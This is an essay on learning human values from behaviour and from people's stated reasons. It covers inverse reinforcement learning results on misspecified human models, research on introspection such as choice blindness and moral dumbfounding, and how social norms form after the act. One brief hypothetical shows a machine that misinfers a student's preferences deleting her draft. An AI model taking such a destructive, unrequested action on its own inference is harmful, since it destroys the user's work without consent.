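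This is the right kind of inference for the woman with the crisps, and it shows that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one. But it gets around the theorem by making a normative assumption. The model defines the preferred option as the one with the higher total reward *before* discounting, so being tempted by a nearby doughnut counts as an error by definition. Someone who thinks people should enjoy themselves while they can might define preference differently, and the behaviour would not prove them wrong.

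The experiment could not test the definition either, because the researchers used human judgement as the standard for a correct answer. They list finding another standard as a priority for future work. The judges were nearly evenly split, and the 54% may not be a true majority because the margin of error was 7 points.

If an observer has the right model of how a person plans, the person's biases can make their values easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several kinds of bias in small artificial environments and measured how much an observer could learn from each. They then tested short-sightedness alone in a driving task. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whether or not she cared much about speed, so her driving revealed almost nothing about her preference. A driver who planned only three steps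 ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching the short-sighted driver removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about which of four possible reward functions she had, as much as narrowing the four down to two.

In the same study, wrongly modelling a biased person's planner as noisily rational could produce worse estimates than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Getting the type of bias right but its strength wrong was often much better than assuming noisy rationality, which is encouraging, since nobody knows the exact strength of anyone's biases. Chan and colleagues knew the type of bias because they had created the simulated people, but an observer who has only behaviour to go on cannot tell whether they have the right type.

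### Learning the planner from data

Psychologists have not discovered every bias, so it would help if a machine could learn how people plan as well as what they find rewarding. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A system that attributes her behaviour to a strong preference for short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night, and could then delete her draft so that she can write it again.

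The researchers simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which some squares carried rewards and some carried penalties. They gave the simulated people various biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, and trained a neural network on 8,000 demonstrations to learn how these people turned rewards into moves. They then scored the inferred rewards by how much reward a machine would collect if it planned with them, as a percentage of the maximum.

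Since the theorem applies here too, Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, but that was not enough, because someone who always maximises one reward function behaves exactly like someone who always minimises its negative. They then tried two remedies. In one, they first trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards. In the other, they gave it no known rewards but started it as a nearly perfect planner and adjusted it from there, which amounts to assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

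Both versions did better than a fixed assumption about the planner. On average, the version with known rewards scored 90% and the one that started from near-perfect planning scored 86%, compared with 80% for assuming noisy rationality and 67% for assuming no errors. But the neural network was an imperfect planner. With an unbiased demonstrator, it scored about 87%, while an exact planner scored 98%. The researchers concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

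The score fell to about 3% for a version that started from scratch, without the assumption of near-perfect planning. But when the researchers moved the walls and asked it to predict what an unbiased demonstrator would do next, it was right 72% of the time, against 64% for the version that had the assumption. The system that was best at predicting behaviour had learned almost nothing about the goals behind it. This is a practical example of the theorem, and it means that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a machine has found someone's values.

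The more recent *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also trains a system on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it can infer rewards from new behaviour, which may be suboptimal in any way. This suits simulations and games, where a designer sets the reward. Using it in ordinary life would require the true rewards of real people, and Chan and colleagues explain why these are difficult to obtain. An experimenter who asks people what they want has to assume that biases do not affect their answers, and cannot tell from the data if that assumption is wrong.

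*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, that the person's policy stays the same over time. People often discover what they like by trying things, so the crisps may just be the first snack she thought of. The method assumes less about the person than earlier work on similar problems, but it still needs some assumption about how their behaviour relates to their rewards.

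### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of human choice will be perfect. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. So it matters whether a nearly correct planner gives nearly correct values.

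In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all possible policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are close to unrelated. They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about the odds that each act leads to each outcome, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one.

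Suppose the observer assumes that a reward tomorrow is worth 0.9 of the same reward today. We can add to the person's reward function a loss of 90 for some act today and a gain of 100 that always follows tomorrow. These cancel, because 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the expanded reward function fits the behaviour as well as the original. But if the true figure is 0.91, the addition has a net value of 1. With a loss of 90,000 and a gain of 100,000, the net value would be 1,000, which could outweigh everything the person actually cares about.

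When someone is nearly indifferent, slight errors in the record can also reverse the inferred preference. A woman who eats crisps on 51 evenings out of 100 behaves almost identically to one who eats them on 49, but under noisy rationality they have opposite preferences. By contrast, a mistake about the size of β does not change the inferred ranking.

These theorems concern what an observer can guarantee, and they allow for some very odd reward functions, such as ones that involve enormous losses followed by enormous gains. Few people have wants like that. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such reward functions might avoid some of the problems, provided the person's true reward function isn't among those excluded. That would be another assumption that an observer cannot check from behaviour alone.

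Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too found that a tiny bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards, but they had to construct the bias to affect exactly the acts in the record. They also studied a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never turns them towards vanilla. Under this condition, they proved that the expected squared error in the reward weights is at most 2/c times the average gap between the true planner and the assumed one, where c is a positive constant. Better models of people would therefore reliably lead to better estimates of their values. Many simulated biases satisfied the condition, and small errors in the planner also did little harm in a test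 with human demonstrations.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether the condition usually holds for people, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Measuring error by the distance between weights can also mislead, because when rewards are small, two reward functions can be very close by this measure and still rank everything in opposite orders. On balance, Hong and colleagues give a good reason to keep improving models of human choice, but not a reason to trust the values inferred from any particular model.

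Two later papers help show which errors are tolerable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed planner is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own, and the output contains no sign of the problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a more positive result for demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about their objective. If they behave as a noisily rational person with a similar reward function would, the learned reward function works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator would.

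This agrees with Skalse and Abate's general finding that assuming noisy rationality works only when a person's errors amount to pursuing a reward function close to their true one. A commuter who slightly overrates the motorway makes this kind of error. The woman who wants fruit but eats crisps does not, because the reward function that best explains her behaviour ranks crisps above fruit.

Choosing which decisions to watch can also reduce the dependence on a perfect planner. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. The aim is to learn how the decision maker weighs treating a healthy person against leaving an ill one untreated. Close cases reveal this trade-off better than obvious ones, and the method can identify it exactly even if the person doesn't decide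 optimally. This works because the question is so narrow and the method assumes the person is trying to avoid serious mistakes.

### What people agree on

The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Most people who hear about the social security numbers think the digits distort what buyers are willing to pay, and hardly anyone concludes that the buyers value chocolate more when their number is high. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. If so, a machine might be able to use the same assumptions.

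Armstrong suggests in *Using lying to detect human values* that these shared assumptions come from people's models of their own values, which evolution reused for interpreting others. Because these models are broadly similar, people tend to agree about each other's values and mistakes. He offers no evidence for this history, and the agreement has limits, as the differences between American and Indian observers show. Agreement would give a machine the same starting point as the people it serves, but it would not prove that the shared assumptions are right.

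He proposes using signs of lying to reach these self-models. People who claim values they plainly don't have often hesitate or grimace, much as they do when they lie about facts. A developer could therefore train an AI system to detect lies about facts, where the truth can be checked, and then apply it to a large collection of statements about values. The normative assumption is that lying about values resembles lying about facts. This assumption is at least explicit, and it lets the developer use evidence beyond people's choices.

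One reader replied that most people who claim values they lack are not lying. They sincerely believe they are kind or love animals, and don't notice when they act otherwise. They would all pass the lie detector. That may be the right result for the manager who unknowingly favours applicants with certain names, because she would sincerely say she values fairness and would be appalled by her own decisions. It seems less right for a man who says he loves animals, neglects his dog, and shrugs when somebody points this out. Armstrong defines a person's values by their self-model, so his method would credit both with the values they claim.

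## Why people cannot state the grounds of their choices and judgements

The observer in the crisps example did not know whether the woman wants the crisps or gives in to them. The obvious way to find out is to ask her. If people could explain their own choices, they could supply the normative assumptions themselves, and a machine would need their behaviour mainly to check what they say.

If a machine asks a woman why she eats crisps, she may not know, and if she says so, it still has only her behaviour to go on. She may also name the wrong cause, saying she loves salt when she actually eats whatever is at the front of the cupboard. That is worse than no answer, because a machine that believes her will start buying salted nuts. Or she may recognise the real cause once somebody points it out, and wish it didn't influence her. A machine could learn a lot from that reaction, because her behaviour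 can't show that she feels this way.

### Asking for reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers were asked to pick the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost all of them denied it.

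In a 2014 review of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions, Ben Newell and David Shanks object that position may have influenced the shoppers through something they did notice. Suppose a shopper compares the pairs from left to right and prefers each new pair unless the previous one was clearly better. She ends up with the last pair, and "it seemed the best quality" is a fair report of how she chose. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest a similar habit, and they accept that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

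In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon". Later they had to name a detergent, and those who had learned this pair were more likely to say Tide. Across eight such pairs, learning the words raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all could still remember the pairs, but hardly anyone gave them as a reason for their answer. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

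Some of those answers may have been true. If 10% would have given the expected answer without the word pairs, then the pairs made no difference to about half of the students who gave it, and we can't tell from the experiment which half. Asking students directly about the pairs' influence did not help much either. About a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, but for some words nobody claimed an influence, and for at least one word, the number who claimed an influence was 2.4 times the researchers' estimate of the number influenced.

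Nisbett and Wilson chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so the results are weak evidence of how often people are wrong in general. But the researchers guessed no better than the participants. Most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that seemed irrelevant to them did influence people.

### Where the answers come from

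People are often stumped when asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name, but rarely when asked why they liked a party. Nisbett and Wilson think people can answer the second question easily because they draw on general knowledge about what causes what. Someone who says he enjoyed the party because of the people there has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies weren't there.

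If people explain their judgements from general knowledge, a stranger with the same knowledge should explain them about as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a candidate's application to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts about the situation, such as whether the candidate was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the candidate and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other women, who never saw the application, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgement.

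For ratings of the candidate's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The strangers did just as well, at 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the candidate was, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the strangers were about as inaccurate. Readers and strangers agreed closely with each other on all four ratings, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups drew on the same shared theories, which are right about intelligence because the culture has fairly clear ideas about what should count as a sign of it.

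If this is right, a machine that asks people for their reasons mostly gets what a stranger would have guessed. But each of these correlations rests on only five averages, one per fact, so the low ones are very imprecise. Averages can also hide individual knowledge, since one woman may know that spilled coffee put her off and another that she found it endearing, and the two effects cancel out in the group. A later reanalysis of the experiment found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own reasons. Critics also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and suggested studying when people have access to their reasons instead of whether they do.

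The timing of the question probably matters. Nisbett and Wilson asked people about their choices seconds or minutes afterwards, and they concede that someone they had trained to observe her own thinking might do better if interrupted mid-thought. A machine in someone's home could ask at that moment, but few people would enjoy the interruptions.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) could show that a group's explanations were wrong overall, but usually not that a particular person's explanation was wrong. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it became perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness research, but no programme of experiments continued its work.

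The same laboratory, at Lund University in Sweden, had already devised a way to test individuals' explanations of their choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Each person saw 15 pairs, and for three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had not chosen.

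Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) when they happened. Including those they claimed to have noticed when questioned later, the figure was no more than 26%. The researchers call this choice blindness. It didn't depend on the faces looking alike, and people with unlimited time to choose noticed more switches but still missed most of them. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a trick.

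Participants then explained choices they hadn't made. Some explanations could not have been true, because they mentioned something that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde woman. Others must have come from the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling in the switched photograph. Many would have fitted either face. Three raters who didn't know which photographs had been switched found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real and switched choices.

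This is clear evidence of rationalisation, which means giving reasons afterwards for an act or judgement that those reasons did not produce. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading on which the reasons people give are usually invented. Their experiment does not establish that, because a person who can fluently explain a choice she never made may still explain her real choices correctly. But it does undermine the use of fluency and confidence as signs of truth, and a machine that relies on what people say would have little else to judge by.

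The result also depends on how sensitive the test for awareness is. Psychologists in Newell and Shanks's tradition want the most sensitive test available, such as asking people right after each choice whether this is the photograph they chose. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that this question would probably have revealed more awareness, and they have no doubt that most people would have noticed the switches if told to look for them. But they wanted to study ordinary conversation, in which people aren't looking for switches. Ordinary conversation is more relevant to a machine that learns from casual explanations, though a designer who can choose the questions could use the stricter test.

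A face on a card matters very little, of course. Nobody had to live with the woman in the photograph.

### Reversed moral opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people notice when their answers to moral questions are reversed. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated issues in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When the participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements underneath, next to the participant's own marks. The experimenter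 then asked the participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

People corrected about 47% of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that three independent raters agreed on which side they were arguing. People with stronger opinions noticed more often, but 31% of the reversals of the most extreme answers, a 1 or a 9, went unnoticed. People who thought of themselves as having strong moral views noticed no more often than the rest.

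Hall and colleagues argue against concluding that these people had no moral values, since that would mean about half of Swedes have no real view on the best-known moral questions of the day. The participants may instead have trusted the form. Someone who finds a 9 in her own handwriting beside a statement has good evidence that she agreed with it a few minutes ago, and she can then look for reasons why. On email surveillance she can easily find reasons for either side, because she probably values both privacy and safety. In that case the trick changed her verdict on how to weigh the two, but the arguments for both verdicts drew on things she cares about. A machine might therefore learn more from the considerations people mention than from the side they choose.

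The Lund group later found that people also infer what they want from their own movements. In experiments reported in *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through the wrong action, and this changed their later preferences.

A switch may affect people even when they don't notice it. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) found that participants were less confident in their switched answers than in their real ones, even when they had accepted the switch. Raters in the face experiment found no such difference, but they were judging transcripts, not rating their own confidence. A machine that asked people how sure they were might recover some information that it would miss if it only asked them why.

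Asking people later whether they have changed their minds would be less useful. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study of high-school students who had given their opinions in a questionnaire on busing, the American policy of transporting pupils to other districts to integrate schools racially. Each group discussed the issue with a well-prepared student who secretly worked for the researchers and argued against the group's view. Most of those in favour of busing ended up opposed. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion and warned that they would check the answers against the questionnaire. On average, the students who had supported busing remembered having opposed it.

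### Judgements that outlast their reasons

In the Lund surveys, people easily gave reasons for the new verdict after the verdict had changed. Moral dumbfounding is almost the reverse, because people keep their verdict even when they run out of reasons for it.

The best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, and no harm comes of it. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They mention the danger of inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They say the siblings will be hurt, although the story rules this out. Eventually many say they can't explain it but just know it is wrong. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, interviewed students about stories like this one, and the interviewer argued against each reason the students gave.

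The idea became far more influential than the study behind it. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes such findings as a central motivation for the view that moral judgements come from fast, unconscious intuition. Yet the 2000 study had about 30 participants and appeared only in a Lund University report series. The doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018) notes that this study was the only direct evidence for the phenomenon.

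Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, offer the simpler explanation that many readers do not believe the story. They are told that nobody was hurt, but they doubt it because of what they know about families. If so, they have a good reason for their verdict, and the interviewer has refused to accept it. People can also object to the risk. Driving home drunk is wrong even if the driver hits nobody, and the siblings could not have known that things would turn out well.

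This objection is strong, because the interview makes it hard to distinguish a person who has no reason from one whose reason has been ruled out. Some people may really have had only a feeling. But even if dumbfounding is common, it matters for value learning that the people in these interviews kept judgements they could not defend. Being unable to explain a judgement is therefore poor evidence that someone would reject it on reflection.

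In 2006, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser compared the principles that guided people's judgements with the principles people mentioned when they justified them. They tested three principles: that it is worse to harm someone by acting than by failing to act, worse to harm them as a means to a goal than as a foreseen side effect, and worse to harm them by physical contact than without it. All three affected people's judgements. In their justifications, people generally appealed to physical contact and to the difference between acting and failing to act, but not to the difference between a means and a side effect.

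People know some of the grounds of their moral judgements but may not know others. They can also state a principle without endorsing it. Someone might realise that she judged a killing more harshly because the killer touched the victim, and then decide that touching should not make a difference. Someone else might never have heard of the distinction between means and side effects, but adopt it when a philosopher explains it. A list of the principles that people can state could therefore include some they reject and omit others they would accept.

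### How a rule becomes a habit

A person may follow a principle she can't state because she used to think about it and no longer needs to. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) turns this familiar idea into a general theory. It models a person as having something like a large language model in the brain. In a given situation, the person completes a pattern, as if answering the question "what does a person such as I do in a situation such ..."

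In this theory, a norm can affect the answer through memory or through the connections in the network that completes the patterns. A newly learned explicit norm is a memory that the person has to retrieve and hold in mind, much as a user puts an instruction in a chatbot's prompt. Each time she acts on it, the experience slightly adjusts the network's connections, possibly with the help of replay during sleep. After enough repetition, the network produces the right behaviour without the memory, and the explicit norm has become implicit.

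Suppose a woman moves to a country where people take off their shoes at the door. In the first week she has to remember the rule, and sometimes she remembers a little late. Three years later she slips her shoes off while talking on the phone, and feels vaguely uncomfortable in a house where everyone keeps theirs on.

She could still tell a visitor the rule, so repetition explains why she no longer needs words to follow it, but not why people cannot state their reasons. Leibo and colleagues explain this with a second source of implicit norms, learning from examples. Most people never had a rule for conversational distance. They learned what distance to keep from thousands of encounters in which other people leaned in or edged away, and the network stores the result as many small adjustments. When asked for their reasons, they have to construct them on the spot. The theory therefore treats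 rationalisation as ordinary pattern completion, in which the network starts from an act and fills in a plausible reason for it.

The theory also explains why a distracting mental task affects some answers more than others. Rehearsing a string of digits, for example, keeps interrupting the steps needed to work through a stated rule. Applying an implicit norm takes only a short step, so the task disrupts it less. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which this kind of task removed people's rationalisations but left their moral judgements intact. If the reasons had produced the judgements, the task should have impaired the judgements too.

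Implicit norms should also be hard to argue away. Someone who feels that she ought to give to a distant charity may decide that she needn't, because richer people give nothing. She can't use such an argument to change her sense of how close to stand to other people. On this theory, only repetition changes an implicit norm, and repetition is no more likely to change the norm for good reasons than for bad ones.

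This is still a theory, which Leibo and colleagues use to reinterpret existing findings and defend mainly as simpler than its rivals. The older theory, that people have one fast mental system and one slow one, also predicts that mental load will interfere with reasoning more than with intuition. As biological support, they cite studies in which language models predict brain activity while people listen to speech. Those studies concern how people understand sentences, rather than how they learn social norms such as lowering their voices in a library.

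If the theory is broadly right, though, an observer cannot tell from how a habit formed, or how smoothly it runs, whether the person would approve of it. A nurse cleans her hands at every door, and a manager turns to the men in the room whenever he has a technical question, both without thinking about it. Both habits could have formed through repetition, and neither person may have a reason in mind at the time. The nurse would almost certainly approve of her habit if a colleague pointed it out, while the manager might be embarrassed by his.

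### Motives that are costly to admit

People don't notice their habits because they never need to put them into words. In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), the writer and software engineer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson argue that people also hide some motives from themselves because revealing those motives to others would harm them. A man may give to charity partly so that others will think him generous. If he admitted this, he would lose the credit, and if he knew it and denied it, he might give himself away. He is safest if he sincerely believes that he only wants to help.

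This idea explains why false reasons tend to be flattering. Leibo and colleagues describe a related effect in experiments by Dan Kahan, who gave people a table of results that was easy to misread. For example, a table might show that crime fell in 200 cities with a gun ban and rose in 100, while it fell in 80 cities without a ban and rose in 20. The ban looks good if one compares 200 with 80, but crime fell in only 67% of the cities with a ban, against 80% of those without. People often made such mistakes when the correct answer went against their politics, and those who were better with numbers could be more biased, because they were better at explaining the correct answer away. So asking people to think harder about their reasons will not always produce truer ones.

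Nisbett and Wilson's experiments nevertheless suggest that people can be unaware of what caused their response even when they have nothing to hide. The researchers deliberately chose situations in which participants would have little reason to protect their self-esteem, such as explaining why they had thought of Tide detergent. Reluctance to admit the real reasons therefore can't be the general explanation of why people misreport them, although it may make misreporting worse when people have more to lose.

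To show that a motive is hidden because admitting it would be harmful, we need evidence that people report it more accurately when admitting it would do them less harm. Behaviour alone is not enough. If the man gives more when the charity publishes his name, he may want admiration, or he may hope that his example will encourage his neighbours. Simler and Hanson favour the first explanation. It is often plausible, but so is the second, and his donations fit both. There is also a danger of treating his denial as further evidence of selfishness, since a machine that did so could attribute almost any selfish motive to almost anyone, whatever the person said.

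### Recognising a cause and rejecting it

Of the three ways asking people for their reasons could go wrong, the evidence best supports the first-person report of a false cause. The clearest examples come from choice blindness experiments, in which some participants gave reasons that could not have been theirs. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments support the same conclusion at the group level. It is much less clear how common false reasons are outside such experiments, where people face real consequences and nobody secretly swaps the option they chose.

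People say "I don't know" less often than one might expect, because they easily produce an answer. Dumbfounding would be the main exception, but the evidence for it is thin.

The evidence is weakest for people who recognise a cause and reject it, yet the worry about instincts that people would disown depends on this evidence. Researchers have often told participants what really influenced them. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people received electric shocks after taking a dummy pill. Those who had been told that the pill would cause a pounding heart and shaking hands tolerated four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for the shocks' effects. When the experimenter explained this, participants typically found the idea interesting and thought it probably applied to many people, but not to them. One suggested that he had got used to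 shocks while building radios as a boy.

These people rejected the explanation as untrue, which is different from accepting that it is true and wishing it were not. Participants also rejected the explanation in studies by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present. The researchers asked about this in every way they could think of, and participants always denied that the others had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson say that people who knew about the effect would surely try to resist it. That seems likely, since most of us would not want to leave a stranger without help just because other people were there. But it is still a guess, because the participants denied being affected and so never said whether they would want to resist the effect.

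Hiring is the usual example, but it is disputed whether the automatic associations blamed for biased choices affect how people treat each other. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words and faces into pairs. Faster responses to some pairings, such as white faces with pleasant words, are taken as a sign of an automatic association. Reviews have generally found that scores predict conduct only weakly. Defenders of the test reply, correctly, that a weak effect can do a lot of harm across thousands of decisions, but that doesn't make the score a good guide to any one manager. A manager whose score shows such an association may still have treated every applicant fairly. Her hiring record would be better evidence, provided that it was long enough and the applicants were comparable.

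A system for learning her values could show her from that record that she called back applicants with certain names more often than equally qualified others, and ask whether she wants to keep doing so. Asking why she chose these people would invite her to make something up. She might dispute the pattern, defend it or be dismayed by it. She could also be wrong about how she would feel next week, and the Lund experiments give some reason to ask more than once. But she would be answering a question about something she can look at, and would not need to know what went on in her head at the time.

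## How norms work through judgement after the act

The manager could judge her hiring record because she had already done the hiring. Communities also often judge after the act. Somebody does something that no rule covers, other people approve or object, and everyone who noticed has a precedent for the next case.

Suppose a family films a funeral on a phone so that relatives abroad can watch. The congregation has no rule about this. An aunt glares at the phone, a cousin thanks the family afterwards, and two neighbours complain on the way home that it spoiled the service. A month later, another family remembers the glare, so they ask the priest before filming and put the phone on a stand at the back, and nobody objects. After ten such funerals, people take a camera at the back for granted and are shocked when a guest walks up to the coffin with a phone, even though nobody has announced a rule.

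A system that had observed this congregation for years might have learned that its members value both quiet and family, but it could not have observed how they would weigh the two in this case, because they had not yet done so.

### Two definitions of a norm

In *The Grammar of Society* (2005), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a rule as a social norm in a group if enough members know about it and prefer to follow it as long as they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should. Some norms also carry a threat of punishment. A man who wears black to a funeral only because other people do and would mind if he didn't is following a norm. If he would wear black even when everyone else came in yellow, he is acting on a habit or a conviction.

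Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative. Sanctions are other people's reactions, from a smile to a prison sentence. The pattern has to hold among people who are mostly strangers, so one family's birthday customs don't qualify.

"Conventional" here means that people repeat the pattern because of precedent. Leibo and colleagues make this precise with a thought experiment. A mourner remembers many funerals where guests kept their phones in their pockets. If she is sensitive to convention and we replaced some of those memories with memories of guests filming, she would become more likely to film. The more memories we replaced, the more likely she would be to film.

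Leibo and colleagues similarly define a sanction by its effect on what someone would do next. Suppose the mourner is 60% likely to film, but only 30% likely after seeing the aunt glare at somebody else. The glare counts as a sanction because it reversed which act was more likely. A sanction doesn't have to hurt anyone, or even reach its target. They give the example of telling a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears the remark, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, and may vote accordingly.

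Wearing black to funerals is a norm under both definitions, but they fit the filming example differently. Bicchieri's definition starts with a rule that people know about. There was no such rule at the first funeral, and even after the tenth, the guests may not be able to state one. The definition by sanctions requires only that their reactions be regular, so it suits implicit norms better. It works less well for norms that nobody breaks. For example, people firmly expect guests not to sell raffle tickets at a graveside, though hardly anyone has seen it happen. Leibo and colleagues could reply that people extend the pattern from similar cases, but an observer who recorded only sanctions would have no data on this norm.

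Under either definition, a norm can exist that hardly anyone likes. Perhaps most of the congregation would be happy to see phones at funerals, but each member thinks the others would be offended. So they all keep their phones in their pockets, and some may frown at a guest who doesn't. The members are mistaken about each other, but they still hold these expectations and act on them. Leibo and colleagues accept that some norms serve no material purpose and others do harm. A machine that has correctly learned a community's norm may therefore still be wrong about what its members value.

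Early reactions probably matter more than later ones. Once a norm is established, one dissenter adds a single precedent against many. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which a minority had to reach about 25% of a group before the whole group adopted its convention. A single reaction can have more influence before a norm forms, because there are no precedents to outweigh. If the aunt had missed the first funeral, the congregation might have come to accept phones beside the coffin. Even someone who knew exactly what every member cared about couldn't have predicted that outcome from their values alone.

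### Why judgement comes late

New technology creates situations that nobody foresaw. In 1950, for example, nobody could have written etiquette for filming a funeral on a phone. Familiar events can also combine in unforeseen ways. People know how to behave at a funeral and at a child's birthday party, but they may not know what to do when one family has both on the same afternoon.

Consequences can also take a long time to appear. The film of the funeral might stay on a relative's laptop for years, or it might leak and strangers might mock the widow online. The guests who thanked the family in March could then be furious with them by September, even though the family has done nothing since.

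Observers also usually see an act before they hear the reasons for it. The aunt glares at the phone and learns only later, over lunch, that the dead man's sister was watching from a hospital bed. She may change her mind, but some of the people who saw her glare have already gone home and will treat it as a precedent.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, divide the information about a decision into what only the person deciding knows, what only the person judging knows, and what both know. The family knew about the sister, but the aunt didn't. Anyone who judges the family in September knows about the leak, which the family could not have known about in March.

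### Speed limits and reasonable care

Lawmakers must choose how much to settle before people act. With a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, a driver knows what the law requires before she starts the engine. If the police stop her, the court only needs to establish how fast she was going. The law of negligence instead requires reasonable care. A court decides after the crash whether reasonable care meant slowing to 35 on a particular bend, in the rain, near a school.

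In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules, which lawmakers give content before people act, from standards, which courts give content afterwards. Which is better depends largely on how often the question comes up. Suppose a speed limit takes 1,000 hours of research and debate to write, and then one hour of a court's time per case. A law against "excessive speed" takes 10 hours to write but 20 hours per case, because each court has to work out what was excessive. The speed limit takes less time overall from the 53rd case. For something that happens twice in a century, it makes sense to leave the decision to the courts. The standard is also harder on drivers, who each have to guess what a court would decide.

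The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason for judging some cases after the act that would hold even if lawmakers had unlimited resources. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that general rules have clear cases and doubtful ones, and called this their open texture. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and until the toy car turns up, they have not decided how much peace in the park they would give up so that children can play. On Hart's account, settling the case also makes their original aim more definite.

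If Hart is right, an observer who reads the lawmakers' minds perfectly on the day they pass the ban won't find an answer about toy cars. But some new cases don't need a judge. A ban on vehicles obviously covers a model of car that goes on sale next year.

Court decisions can gradually turn a standard into something more like a rule. Suppose a toymaker buys paint from a supplier with a history of selling lead paint, doesn't test it, and poisons several children. Once a court has decided that reasonable care required a test, the next toymaker knows to test paint from that supplier. He still has to guess whether the precedent extends to a supplier with a clean record.

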